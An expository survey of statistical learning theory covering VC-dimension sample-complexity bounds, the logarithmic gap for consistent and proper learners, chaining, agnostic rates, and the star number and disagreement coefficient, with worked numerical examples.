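The bound grows with 1/ε because of the common point. An earlier argument by Blumer and colleagues spread the probability evenly over the shattered points and gave a lower bound of order d examples, with no 1/ε factor. For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, that lower bound is 10 examples, compared with 28 from Ehrenfeucht and colleagues and 75 from a sharper version by Devroye and Lugosi.

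Blumer and colleagues also give a simpler argument for the log(1/δ) term. Suppose two hypotheses agree on a point of probability 1 − ε and disagree on a point of probability ε. If the rare point is absent from the sample, the learner can only guess which hypothesis is the target. The probability of this is (1 − ε)^n, which exceeds δ unless n is at least about (1/ε)·ln(1/δ). For ε = δ = 0.01, this requires 456 examples, more than the 75 required above for d = 10.

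For the same d, ε and δ, the general bound for consistent learners requires about 29,500 examples. Most of the gap between this and 456 comes from constants, which depend on how tight the proof is. But the ratio between the two bounds also grows like log(1/ε) as ε shrinks, and changing the constants can't remove that growth.

### The gap up to 2004

For some classes, the bound for finite classes already matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Consider conjunctions over v true-or-false variables, such as "the first is true and the third is false". A conjunction can require each variable to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, so there are 3^v ways to write one. The VC dimension is at least v, so ln|H| is at most 1.1·d, and the two bounds match. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues drew the same conclusion for several other classes of logical formulas, but for half-spaces and rectangles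 they could show only that the known algorithms were within a factor of log(1/ε) of the lower bound.

A better proof cannot close the remaining gap for consistent learners in general, because for some classes and distributions a consistent learner's error is of order d·log(n/d)/n. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues reported in 1989 that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth had already found such classes for every d. It remained open whether every class has at least one learner, consistent or not, whose error matches the lower bound.

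Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1990), in *Predicting {0,1}-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points*, came close to an answer by dropping the requirement that the learner return a member of the class. Their strategy only predicts the label of one new point. Suppose there are n + 1 points and the label of a randomly chosen one is missing. The other n labels either determine the missing label or leave two possible patterns that differ only at that point. For each such pair, the strategy decides beforehand which pattern to predict. These choices can be made so that each pattern is the one rejected in at most d pairs. For any target, the strategy is then wrong for at most d of the n + 1 possible positions of the missing label, so its expected error is at most d/(n + 1).

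Like the double-sample proof, this argument treats all arrangements of the points as equally likely, but it never adds failure probabilities over patterns, so no logarithm appears. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the expected error is at most 0.001. Li, Long and Srinivasan (2001) showed in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning* that the bound is the best possible up to a factor that tends to 1.

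A learner with small expected error can still occasionally have a large error. If the expected error is at most d/n, then by Markov's inequality the error exceeds d/(nδ) with probability at most δ. For δ = 0.05 in the same example, this bound is 0.02, not much better than the 0.026 for any consistent learner. A modified version of the strategy needs on the order of (d/ε)·log(1/δ) examples, which replaces the factor log(1/ε) with log(1/δ). This reduces the number of examples when δ is much larger than ε, but increases it when δ is much smaller.

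Warmuth (2004), in *The Optimal PAC Algorithm*, posed the question as an open problem to the learning theory community. According to Simon (2015), in *An Almost Optimal PAC Algorithm*, Warmuth conjectured that the strategy of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth would match the lower bound with high probability as well as on average. That conjecture later turned out to be false, but Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, matched the bound for every class with a majority vote over consistent hypotheses. At the same conference where Warmuth posed the problem, Auer and Ortner presented their work on intersection-closed classes. These include the class of sets of at most d points, for which one consistent learner's error includes the full log factor and another's does not.

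## Imperfect labels and the square-root rate

The argument for consistent learners works because a bad hypothesis is unlikely to classify every training example correctly. When the labels are imperfect, even the best hypothesis in the class makes mistakes, so ERM has to compare mistake counts, and chance can put them in the wrong order. Suppose one interval of weights mislabels 20% of men and another mislabels 21%. On 1,000 examples they make 200 and 210 mistakes on average, but each count typically varies by about 13, so the worse interval will often make fewer mistakes.

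A guarantee for ERM therefore relies on uniform convergence. If every hypothesis has training error within ε of its true error, then the hypothesis ERM chooses has true error within 2ε of the best in the class.

### The pattern count with mistakes allowed

The double-sample argument carries over with small changes. Let A be the event that some hypothesis has a gap above ε, and draw n imaginary examples as before. Let B be the event that some hypothesis has training and imaginary errors more than ε/2 apart. By Chebyshev's inequality, if n is at least 2/ε², a hypothesis's error on the imaginary examples is within ε/2 of its true error with probability at least 1/2. So whenever A happens, B happens with probability at least 1/2, which gives P(A) ≤ 2·P(B).

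Now we pair each training example with the imaginary one in the same position, and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which of the two goes into the training half. This changes no probabilities. If a hypothesis mislabels exactly one example of a pair, the coin moves the difference between its mistake counts on the two halves up or down by 1. If it mislabels both or neither, the pair has no effect. The difference is therefore a sum of at most n random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, such a sum exceeds t in absolute value with probability at most 2e^(−t²/(2n)). With t = εn/2, a single pattern causes event B with probability at most 2e^(−ε²n/8).

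Once the labels of the 2n examples are fixed, a hypothesis's pattern determines its mistakes, so there are again at most (2en/d)^d cases. The union bound gives

P(A) ≤ 4·(2en/d)^d·e^(−ε²n/8),

and setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives

ε = sqrt(8·(d·ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ))/n).

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved this inequality in 1971, with the growth function in place of (2en/d)^d. For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it gives the bound of 0.27 mentioned earlier. ERM's error is then guaranteed only to be within 0.54 of the best hypothesis's error, which is too weak to be useful. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes about 408,000 examples by this formula.

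### Why the rate is slower

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound whatever a hypothesis's true error, but mistake counts vary less when that error is near 0 than when it is near 1/2. On 10,000 examples, a hypothesis with error 1/2 makes about 5,000 mistakes, give or take 50, while one with error 0.001 makes about 10, give or take 3. In general, the training error on n examples of a hypothesis with true error p varies by about sqrt(p/n) when p is small.

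Bernstein's inequality takes this into account. If we use it in place of Hoeffding's, the gap for a hypothesis of error p is at most about

sqrt(p·K/n) + K/n, where K = d·ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ),

leaving constants aside. When p is an ordinary constant such as 0.2, the first term dominates and we are back at the square-root rate. When the hypothesis makes no training mistakes, its gap is p itself, so p ≤ sqrt(p·K/n) + K/n. Solving this gives p ≤ 2.6·K/n, which is the faster rate for consistent learners.

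No learner can avoid the square root itself. Suppose the class shatters d points, each with probability 1/d, and each point's label is positive with probability slightly above or slightly below 1/2. In the running example, each point appears about 1,000 times. If the chance of a positive label is either 51.6% or 48.4%, the number of positive labels averages 516 or 484, with a standard deviation of about 16. The majority label then differs from the more likely label about 16% of the time, and no method does better than choosing the majority label. Each wrong choice adds 3.2 percentage points to the error at that point, so the average excess error over the best hypothesis is about 0.005. The same calculation for general d and n gives about 0.16·sqrt(d/n). *Localization of VC Classes* (Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke, 2016) quotes a lower bound of a constant times sqrt(d/n) + sqrt(log(1/δ)/n) for every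 learning algorithm.

This lower bound contains no logarithm, while the upper bound from the pattern count contains ln(2en/d) under the square root. In the agnostic case, the upper bound is too large.

### Chaining

Suppose two hypotheses differ on a fraction q of the n training points. Only those qn points can make their gaps differ, and a sum of qn random signs is typically about sqrt(qn) in size. After division by n, the two gaps differ by about sqrt(q/n). At n = 10,000 this is 0.01 for hypotheses that differ everywhere, but 0.001 for hypotheses that differ on one point in a hundred. When q is small, a bound on the first gap therefore needs only a small correction to cover the second. The pattern-counting argument doesn't use this, because it bounds the gap for each pattern separately.

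Chaining reaches each hypothesis through a sequence of increasingly close approximations and applies the union bound to the steps between them. Zhang (2026) gives a short version of the proof in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning*. Let the distance between two hypotheses be √q, so that a step of length u changes the gap by about u/√n. The proof requires a bound on how many hypotheses can all be more than u apart, and David Haussler showed in 1995 that there are at most (C/u)^(2d), where C is a constant.

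Unlike the Sauer–Shelah count, this number does not depend on n. A cut on a line can label 10,000 points in 10,001 ways, but we can choose at most 11 of these labelings so that any two differ on at least a tenth of the points. With a million points, the maximum is still 11. In the count (en/d)^d, two hypotheses are different even if they disagree on only one point.

For each level k = 0, 1, 2, ..., we choose as many hypotheses as possible with pairwise distances above 2^(−k). Every hypothesis in the class then lies within 2^(−k) of a chosen one, which we call its representative at level k, since otherwise we could have added it. To reach a given hypothesis, we move from its representative at level 0 to its representative at level 1, and so on until the representative labels every training point as the hypothesis does. By the triangle inequality, the step from level k−1 to level k has length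 at most 2^(−k) + 2^(−(k−1)) = 3·2^(−k).

The number of possible steps into level k is at most the product of the numbers of representatives at the two levels, so by Haussler's bound its logarithm is at most a constant times d·(k+1). The largest of N random quantities of typical size s is at most about s·sqrt(2·ln N). Hence the largest change at level k is at most a constant times

2^(−k)·sqrt(d·(k+1)/n).

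The sum of 2^(−k)·sqrt(k+1) over all k converges to about 2.69, so the expected largest gap in the class is at most a constant times sqrt(d/n).

In its continuous form, the sum becomes the integral of sqrt(2d·ln(C/u)) over u from 0 to 1, divided by √n. The integrand grows without limit as u approaches 0, but slowly enough that the integral is finite. The average of ln(C/u) over this range is ln C + 1, and an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average, so the integral is at most sqrt(2d·(ln C + 1)).

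The single union bound combined the largest count, from the finest resolution, with the largest fluctuation, from the coarsest. In the chain, large counts occur only with short steps. The first four levels contribute 89% of the sum, and adding more training points only adds terms at the end.

Zhang notes that replacing one example changes the largest gap by at most 1/n. By a standard inequality, the largest gap therefore exceeds its mean by at most sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. This adds 0.012 in the running example. With the same probability, the excess error of ERM is at most a constant times (sqrt(d/n) + sqrt(ln(1/δ)/n)), which matches the lower bound. Ben-David and colleagues credit this result to a 1994 paper by Michel Talagrand.

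Large constants can cancel the improvement from removing the logarithm. Mathiasen and colleagues use a version of the chaining bound that limits the expected gap to 60·sqrt(d/n). In the running example this is 1.9, while the Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound gives 0.27. The chaining bound is smaller only when n/d exceeds about 10^194. Still, the rate without the logarithm better describes how the gap behaves. For cuts on a line and labels that are all negative, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds every gap at once by sqrt(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 this is 0.014, the same as Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single cut, whereas the Vapnik–Chervonenkis formula with d = 1 gives 0.11.

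### Why chaining does not rescue consistent learners

Chaining removes the logarithm from the square-root rate, so we might hope that it can also remove the logarithm from d·log(n/d)/n. The natural attempt is localisation, which restricts the chain to hypotheses near the target. In the realizable case, a hypothesis of error r disagrees with the target with probability r, so its distance from the target is about √r. To cover all hypotheses of error at most r, the chain can start at the target and take a first step of length √r instead of 1.

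The shorter first step makes the fluctuations smaller by a factor of √r. But at the scale √r Haussler's bound already allows (C/√r)^(2d) representatives, and the logarithm of this number is d·ln(C²/r). The coarse levels, which had long steps but few representatives, are no longer there. The first step then contributes about sqrt(r·d·ln(1/r)/n), and the later ones shrink quickly, so the largest gap among hypotheses of error at most r is of order

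sqrt(r·d·ln(1/r)/n).

For a fixed r such as 0.2 the logarithm is just a constant, but for a consistent learner r shrinks as n grows. A hypothesis of error r with no training mistakes has a gap of exactly r, so r is at most a constant times the expression above. Squaring and dividing by r gives

r ≤ constant·d·ln(1/r)/n,

and so r is at most of order d·log(n/d)/n. With the constant set to 1, solving this for d = 10 and n = 10,000 gives 0.0052, compared with 0.0069 for d·ln(n/d)/n. Chaining thus leads back to the rate that came from counting patterns.

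The step that uses Haussler's bound may still be wasteful, because it counts representatives in the whole class when only those close to the target matter. For cuts on a line, all cuts of error at most r lie in a stretch of probability 2r around the target. However small r is, this stretch contains at most nine cuts if every two of them must differ with probability at least r/4. The logarithm of this local count therefore doesn't grow as r shrinks, and the same calculation gives an error of order d/n. In other classes the neighbourhood of the target contains nearly as many distinct hypotheses as Haussler's bound permits, so the logarithm stays. Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke turned this local count into a complexity measure for classes and used it to bound the error of ERM from above and, under some regularity conditions, from below.

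### Noisy labels with a fast rate

Their results also cover imperfect labels that satisfy Massart's noise condition. Under this condition, the best possible rule belongs to the class, and at every point the label agrees with this rule with probability at least (1 + h)/2. The realizable case is h = 1, and if 10% of labels flip at random, h is 0.8.

A hypothesis that disagrees with the best rule with probability q then has an excess error of at least h·q. So hypotheses with an excess of r disagree with the best rule with probability at most r/h, and the difference between their gaps is of order sqrt((r/h)·d·log/n), where "log" stands for the local logarithm. Setting this equal to r gives r = d·log/(n·h). In the form that Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke attribute to Massart and Nédélec, the bound on ERM's excess error is, up to a constant,

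(d/(n·h))·log(n·h²/d) + log(1/δ)/(n·h).

With 10% of labels flipped at random, d = 10 and a million examples, the first term is 0.00014, while sqrt(d/n) is 0.0032. So imperfect labels do not always lead to a slow rate. The slow rate comes from points where the two labels are almost equally likely. In the lower-bound example with labels near 50%, h equals sqrt(d/n), so d/(n·h) also equals sqrt(d/n).

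### The best achievable error as a parameter

Without any condition on the noise, a bound can still depend on L*, the best error in the class. If L* is small, the hypotheses that ERM might return all have errors close to L*. Two hypotheses can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so these hypotheses differ from the best one with probability at most about 2L*. Localisation with r = 2L* then gives a bound for ERM. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, derive it from a 2001 result of Li, Long and Srinivasan. With probability at least 1 − δ, ERM's error exceeds L* by at most a constant times

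sqrt(L*·(d·ln(1/L*) + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d·ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ))/n.

The lower bound for all learners has the same form without ln(1/L*) and ln(n/d). Because ln(1/L*) is under the square root, it multiplies the first term by about 1.5 when L* is 0.1, 2.1 when it is 0.01 and 2.6 when it is 0.001. The number of examples needed for a given excess grows by the squares of these factors, about 2.3, 4.6 and 6.9.

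Hanneke and colleagues proved that this factor is unavoidable for every proper learner, including ERM. A proper learner is one that must return a member of the class. There is a constant C such that, for every d and n and every L* between C·d·ln(n/d)/n and 1/C, some class of VC dimension d is hard for every proper learner. For each such learner, there is a distribution with best error L* on which, with probability at least 1/16, the learner's error exceeds L* by at least a constant times sqrt(L*·d·ln(1/L*)/n).

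Their construction uses about d/L* points, and each hypothesis in the class labels exactly d of them negative. All the true labels are positive, so the error of a hypothesis is the total probability of its d negative points. The distribution makes d secret points slightly rarer than the others, so the best hypothesis labels these points negative. A proper learner must guess which points these are from how often each point appears in the sample.

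Suppose d = 10, there are 1,000 points, n = 100,000, and the ten secret points are 20% rarer than the rest. An ordinary point appears about 100 times, give or take 10, and a secret point about 80 times. Given one of each, a learner that picks the point that appears less often would be right about 93% of the time. But about nine of the 990 ordinary points appear 77 times or fewer by chance. The learner's best strategy is to choose the ten points that appear least often, and on average only three or four of these are secret points. Its error is then about 0.0093, while the best hypothesis has error 0.0080.

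The logarithm comes from this competition. The lowest d counts among d/L* points fall below the average by an amount that grows with sqrt(ln(1/L*)), so the secret points must be that much rarer before the learner can find them. A learner that isn't restricted to the class can avoid this problem by labeling every point positive, which makes no mistakes.

### Learners that return something outside the class

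Hanneke and colleagues also constructed an improper learner, DisagreeingExperts, that removes the ln(1/L*) factor for every class. It starts from all hypotheses whose training error is close to the best. If every pair of these disagrees with probability below about L*/ln(1/L*), the small disagreement cancels the logarithm in the localisation bound, so ERM has excess error of order sqrt(L*·d/n).

Otherwise, the learner picks two good hypotheses that disagree more than that. Wherever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. If both have error near L* and they disagree with probability q, then both are wrong at once with probability about L* − q/2. For L* = 0.01, q is at least 0.0022, so this probability is at most about 0.0089. The learner then sets aside the points where the two disagree and repeats the procedure on the rest. After on the order of ln(1/L*)·ln ln(1/L*) rounds, some hypothesis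 has error at most L*/ln(1/L*) on the remaining points. ERM does well there because such a small best error again cancels the logarithm.

The points the learner set aside have total probability at most 8·L*. If that probability is about L*, the sample contains about L*·n of them, and running ERM separately on them gives excess error of order sqrt(d/(L*·n)). This error applies only to the set-aside points, so it adds about sqrt(L*·d/n) to the total. To decide which of the two ERM hypotheses to use on a new point, the final predictor checks whether any of the chosen pairs disagree there.

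With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of this learner exceeds L* by at most a constant times

sqrt(L*·(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + ln⁵(n/d)·(d + ln(1/δ))/n.

The first term is optimal, but the second is much larger than its counterpart in the lower bound. Ignoring constants and δ, the second term exceeds 1 until n/d reaches about 330,000. The learner's bound matches the lower bound only when L* is at least of order ln⁹(n/d)·(d + ln(1/δ))/n, so the case of nearly perfect labels remained unsettled.

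Asilis, Høgsgaard and Velegkas (2025), in *On Agnostic PAC Learning in the Small Error Regime*, covered the other end of this range. Their learner, a vote over ERM hypotheses with a further ERM run for doubtful points, has error at most

2.1·L* + constant·(sqrt(L*·(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n).

This matches the lower bound when L* is at most of order d/n, because the extra 1.1·L* is then no larger than the last term. For larger L* the extra term is a serious loss. With L* = 0.1, the guarantee allows an error of 0.21 however many examples there are. They obtained the smaller of the two bounds by running both learners and choosing between them. This left a gap between the upper and lower bounds for L* between about d/n and ln⁹(n/d)·d/n.

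Mathiasen and colleagues closed it in August 2026. Their learner extends the strategy of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth for predicting one missing label among n points. To handle imperfect labels, they draw a random half of the points that leaves out the point in question, take the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on that half, and look at its prediction for the missing label. The prediction cannot depend on the missing label, so it is right for exactly one of the two possible values. Averaging over random halves gives a weight to each value. A combinatorial theorem then turns the weights into definite predictions. If the best hypothesis makes m mistakes on the n points, the predictions are wrong for at most

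m + 120·sqrt(d·m) + 7202·d

positions of the missing label. The proof uses the VC dimension only through the chaining bound, which is why no logarithm appears.

This controls the error only on average. To get a guarantee with high probability, the learner averages the predictions of versions trained on successively longer parts of the sample, and uses fresh examples to choose the threshold above which the average counts as positive. It does not require L* or δ as input, whereas DisagreeingExperts requires δ. However, the constant in the proof is 2·10^8. For d = 10, δ = 0.05 and perfect labels, the bound is above 1 until n reaches about 3.4 billion, while the bound for any consistent learner is 0.026 at n = 10,000. With perfect labels, much simpler learners are also optimal. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (2026) proves this for a majority vote of three consistent hypotheses, each trained on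 its own third of the data.

The bounds with L* assume that the class has a small VC dimension, but a class can shatter many points that have probability zero and so never appear in a sample. *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning* (November 2026) gives an example in which every version space has a large VC dimension for this reason alone, while a distribution-dependent version of the dimension is at most 1. The paper proves that some learner achieves a bound of the same kind with the smaller dimension in place of d.

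The other paper, by Ben-David and colleagues, assumes that each point always has the same label, although no hypothesis in the class need get every label right. Even without noise in the usual sense, for every d there is a class that needs on the order of d/ε² examples to come within ε of the best hypothesis. But if any two hypotheses in the class differ on at most K points, K^(1/3)·d^(2/3)/ε examples are enough, ignoring δ and logarithms, for a learner that combines ERM with memorising the labels it has seen. The class on which every proper learner loses the factor sqrt(ln(1/L*)) has this property with K = 2d, so an improper learner that memorises labels needs only about d/ε examples on it.

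## Thresholds on a line, where the log factor disappears

Thresholds on a line, the simplest infinite class, have no log factor in their error bound when the labels are perfect, whichever consistent hypothesis the learner returns. The class consists of the cuts from the earlier grid example, placed at every possible position. Its VC dimension is 1, because a threshold that labels a point positive also labels everything to its right positive.

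### The gap around the true threshold

A threshold fits the training data when it lies in the gap between the rightmost negative example and the leftmost positive one. This gap is the version space, which contains the true threshold. If the learner's threshold is to the left of the true one, it mislabels exactly the points between the two, so its error is the probability that a new point falls there.

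Mark off a stretch of probability ε just to the left of the true threshold. A consistent threshold can lie beyond this stretch only if no training example fell inside it, which has probability (1 − ε)^n. The same holds on the right. So the probability that any consistent threshold has error above ε is at most 2(1 − ε)^n, which is at most 2e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ gives

ε = ln(2/δ)/n.

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 0.0037, while the general bound for consistent learners gives 0.035 with d = 1. The grid of cuts gave the same value, but this argument covers every real threshold and every distribution. A single hypothesis chosen before the data arrive has a bound of ln(1/δ)/n, so the bound for the infinite class is no larger than the bound for a list of two hypotheses.

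This bound is almost exact. Both stretches are empty at once with probability (1 − 2ε)^n, so for a continuous distribution with probability at least ε on each side of the threshold, the exact failure probability is 2(1 − ε)^n − (1 − 2ε)^n. Setting this equal to δ = 0.05 gives ε = 0.00367 instead of 0.00369. The learner's choice of threshold within the gap also matters little. If the examples are uniform, the average error is about 1.5/n for the worst consistent threshold and about 0.5/n for the midpoint of the gap, a factor of 3 at every sample size.

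### Nested mistakes

When two thresholds lie on the same side of the true one, the farther one misclassifies every point that the nearer one does. As on the grid of cuts, such thresholds therefore fail on almost the same samples. The double-sample proof has a logarithmic factor because it ignores this overlap.

With n = 1,000, the double-sample proof considers a batch of 2,000 points, on which thresholds produce 2,001 patterns. It bounds each pattern's failure probability as if the pattern made only εn/2 mistakes. But at most two patterns make exactly k mistakes, one on the k points nearest the true threshold on the left and one on the k nearest on the right. Each fails with probability at most 2^(−k), so the sum over all k ≥ εn/2 is at most 4·2^(−εn/2), however large the batch is. With this count, the proof gives an error bound of (2/n)·log₂(8/δ), or 0.015. This is four times the bound from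 the direct calculation, but it has no log factor.

Intervals behave differently from thresholds when the target contains none of the points. Any run of k neighbouring points could then be the set of k mistakes, and a batch of 2,000 points has 1,991 runs of length 10. Runs that don't overlap fail almost independently, so the union bound is no longer loose. For n = 1,000 uniform examples, the interval that fills the widest gap has an error of about 0.007, while the worst consistent threshold averages 0.0015.

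### The star number

The important quantity is the number of separate places where a hypothesis could be wrong while agreeing with the target everywhere else. Hanneke and Yang (2014) formalized this as the star number in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*. A set of points is a star set around a hypothesis h₀ in the class if, for each point, the class contains a hypothesis that disagrees with h₀ on that point and agrees with it on all the others. The star number s is the size of the largest star set, or infinity if there are star sets of every size.

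The star number s is 2 for thresholds. One point on each side of h₀ forms a star set, because moving the threshold past either point leaves the other's label unchanged. Three points cannot form a star set, because two of them lie on the same side of h₀, and no threshold can change the label of the farther one without also changing the label of the nearer one. For intervals, s is infinite. If h₀ is an interval that contains none of the chosen points, replacing it with a tiny interval around any one of them changes only that point's label, however many points there are.

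| Class | VC dimension | Star number |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 2 |
| Half-lines pointing either way | 2 | 2 |
| Intervals of length at least 0.1, points between 0 and 1 | 2 | 20 to 22 |
| All labellings of d points | d | d |
| Intervals | 2 | infinite |
| Half-planes | 3 | infinite |
| Axis-parallel rectangles in the plane | 4 | infinite |

Intervals of length at least w have a star number of about 2/w, because an interval of length w centred on one point misses the neighbouring points only if they are more than w/2 away. Half-lines, the one-dimensional case of half-spaces, have a star number of 2, but half-planes have an infinite star number. Any number of points on a circle form a star set, because a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest.

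The star number is at least d, because a class that shatters d points contains a hypothesis that labels them all negative and, for each point, another that changes only that point's label. No function of d bounds the star number from above, since intervals have d = 2 and an infinite star number.

Hanneke and Yang introduced the star number for active learning, where the learner has plenty of unlabelled points and chooses which labels to ask for. A learner can use binary search to locate a threshold to within an error of 0.01 with about 7 labels. Learning an interval to within error ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels, because a short positive interval could be in any of about 1/ε places. In general, a learner needs at least on the order of min(s, 1/ε) labels when there is no noise, where s is the star number.

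### Where the surviving hypotheses disagree

The star number also bounds the error of learners that do not choose their examples. The region of disagreement is the set of points on which at least two hypotheses in the version space disagree. For thresholds, this region is the gap. Every hypothesis in the version space agrees with the target outside the region, so a consistent learner makes no errors there.

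To bound its probability, draw n + 1 examples and set one aside at random. The point set aside lies in the region of disagreement left by the other n only if some hypothesis agrees with the target on those n and disagrees on this one. The points for which this is true form a star set around the target, so there are at most s of them. Since every point is equally likely to be the one set aside, the region has an average probability of at most

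s/(n + 1).

This also bounds the average error of every consistent learner, without a logarithm. If we set aside each example in turn and predict its label from the rest, a badly chosen consistent hypothesis can be wrong on as many as s of them, whereas the strategy of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth is wrong on at most d. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) studies a learner that declines to answer in the region of disagreement. It never makes a mistake, and the probability that it declines is the probability of that region. For thresholds, it declines on average at most 2 in every n + 1 new points.

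When s is much larger than d, the bound s/(n + 1) is poor. Hanneke proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every consistent learner has error at most a constant times

(d·log(min(s, n)/d) + log(1/δ))/n,

where the first logarithm counts as 1 if it would be smaller. While n is below s, this is the general bound. Once n exceeds s, the logarithm stops growing.

### Training on half the data

The proof splits the sample in two. After the first n/2 examples, the surviving hypotheses disagree only in some region, of probability Q. Whatever hypothesis the learner finally returns is one of these survivors, so all its mistakes lie in that region. About N = Qn/2 of the remaining examples fall there, and they are independent draws from the distribution restricted to the region. The general bound for consistent learners, applied inside the region, says that the returned hypothesis is wrong on a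 share of at most about d·ln(N/d)/N of it. Multiplying by Q gives the overall error. Since Q/N = 2/n, this is about

2d·ln(N/d)/n.

The logarithm now contains N instead of n, and N does not grow with the sample. For intervals of length at least 0.1, d = 2 and s is at most 22. With n = 10,000, the first 5,000 examples leave a region of average probability at most 22/5,001, or 0.0044, so at most about 22 of the other 5,000 examples fall inside it on average. With a million examples, the bound on the region's average probability is a hundred times smaller and the second half is a hundred times larger, so the average is again at most about 22. The factor ln(s/d) is at most ln 11 = 2.4 at both sample sizes, whereas ln(n/d) is 8.5 for 10,000 examples and 13.1 for a million.

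A guarantee with probability 1 − δ needs a high-probability bound on the region itself, which Hanneke obtains by the same split. The region of disagreement can only shrink as data arrive, so the final region lies inside the one left by the first half. The number of second-half examples in that earlier region is of order s, ignoring δ, and none of them fall in the final region. At most s training examples determine each possible region, so a general bound applies, and the final region has probability at most (21s + 16·ln(3/δ))/n.

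Hanneke (2024) gives another proof in *The Star Number and Eluder Dimension*. It treats the regions of disagreement around a target as a class whose VC dimension is the size of the largest star set around that target. The paper reports that later work cut the constant 21 to about 2.8, and proves that for some distributions the region has probability at least (s − 1)/(4n).

The error bound for an arbitrary consistent learner still contains ln(s/d), because a new example can make the learner switch to a hypothesis that is wrong in a different place. This cannot happen to the learner that returns the smallest consistent region of an intersection-closed class, because the set of points it misclassifies, like the region of disagreement, can only shrink as data arrive. Hanneke could therefore apply the split directly to that set, which removed the last logarithmic factor for this learner and gave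 the error bound (21d + 16·ln(3/δ))/n.

Because of its large constants, Hanneke's explicit bound for all consistent learners is 0.35 for thresholds with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, ten times the general bound and about a hundred times the direct calculation. It becomes smaller than the general bound only beyond 10^50 examples. The bound is useful for showing how the error depends on n. Hanneke also proved the converse, that when the star number s is infinite, some consistent learners cannot avoid the log factor. For finite s, the exact size of the worst consistent learner's error is not fully known, and Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke show that d and s alone do not determine it.

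### One distribution and one target

The star number describes the worst case over distributions and targets, so a class with an infinite star number may still have no growing log factor for a particular distribution and target.

Take all hypotheses of error at most r and look at the region where at least one of them is wrong. Divide the probability of this region by r. The disagreement coefficient at r₀ is the largest value of this ratio over all r above r₀, or 1 if that is larger. For thresholds, the hypotheses of error at most r cover a stretch of probability r on each side of the true threshold, so the coefficient is 2. Kenneth Alexander had studied essentially the same quantity in the 1980s under the name of capacity function. Giné and Koltchinskii (2006), in *Concentration inequalities and asymptotic results for ratio type empirical processes*, used a version of it to refine error bounds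 for ERM. Writing θ for the coefficient at d/n, their bound for consistent learners is, up to a constant,

(d·log θ + log(1/δ))/n.

The formula comes from splitting the data in half. If the classifiers consistent with the first half have error of order d/n, they disagree on a region of probability at most about θ·d/n. The number N of second-half examples in that region is then at most of order θ·d, so log(N/d) becomes log θ.

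For intervals, the coefficient depends on the probability p of the target interval. An interval with error below p must overlap the target, so it can be wrong only near the two ends, and the ratio is at most 4. At r = p, the hypotheses include tiny intervals anywhere on the line, so the region of disagreement is the whole line and the ratio is 1/p. The coefficient is the larger of 4 and 1/p, as long as p is above d/n. If the target has probability 0.1, the log factor is at most ln 10 = 2.3 for any sample size. If it has probability 0.0001, then with 10,000 examples p is below d/n, the coefficient is n/d = 5,000, and the log factor is not reduced.

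Hanneke and Yang proved that the largest value of the coefficient at r₀, over all distributions and targets, is exactly min(s, 1/r₀). In the worst case, then, Giné and Koltchinskii's bound has the factor log(min(s, n/d)), where Hanneke's has log(min(s, n)/d). For the class of all labellings of 100 points, s = d = 100. The coefficient can be as large as 100, which gives a factor of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, whereas Hanneke's logarithm is replaced by 1, which agrees with the bound for finite classes. For noisy labels under Massart's condition, Giné and Koltchinskii's bound has the coefficient at d/(n·h²) inside the logarithm, in place of n·h²/d.

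Using the region of disagreement can also make the bound looser than necessary. Suppose each hypothesis labels a single point of the line positive and the examples are uniform between 0 and 1. Every hypothesis then has error zero, but at every point some two hypotheses disagree, so the coefficient is n/d and the bound keeps its full log factor. Hanneke therefore gives a version of the bound that uses a smaller region, chosen so that each hypothesis of error at most r is wrong outside it with probability at most r/16. In this example that region is empty and the logarithm becomes a constant. This version also removes the log factor for half-spaces under certain well-behaved distributions.

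Which classes have the log factor also changes when the distribution and target stay fixed as n grows. In *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Hanneke and Xu (2024) let the constants in the bound depend on the distribution and ask how fast the average error of the worst consistent learner falls. For every finite class it falls exponentially. For an infinite class of finite VC dimension it falls in the worst case like 1/n or like log(n)/n. Thresholds on the whole numbers have the rate 1/n, and the class of hypotheses that label one whole number positive has the rate log(n)/n. A condition on infinite sequences of points determines which of the two rates a class has. Hanneke and Xu had expected the star number to determine this, but some classes with an infinite star number have the rate 1/n for every fixed distribution.

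### How rare a finite star number is

Every finite class has a finite star number, since a star set of size s requires s + 1 different hypotheses. This helps little if s is far larger than the sample size n. Intervals with endpoints stored in 64 bits have a star number around 10^19, so min(s, n) is n.

A finite star number s is unusual among infinite classes. Hanneke's 2024 paper relates s to the Littlestone dimension L, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner when it must predict labels one at a time, seeing each true label after its prediction. For a finite class H, s·L is at least log₂|H|. This holds because a learner that can ask for the label of any point can identify the target with at most s·L questions. Since q yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^q hypotheses, |H| is at most 2^(s·L). For 2^20 thresholds, s is 2 and L is 20, so s·L is 40, while binary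 search needs 20 questions.

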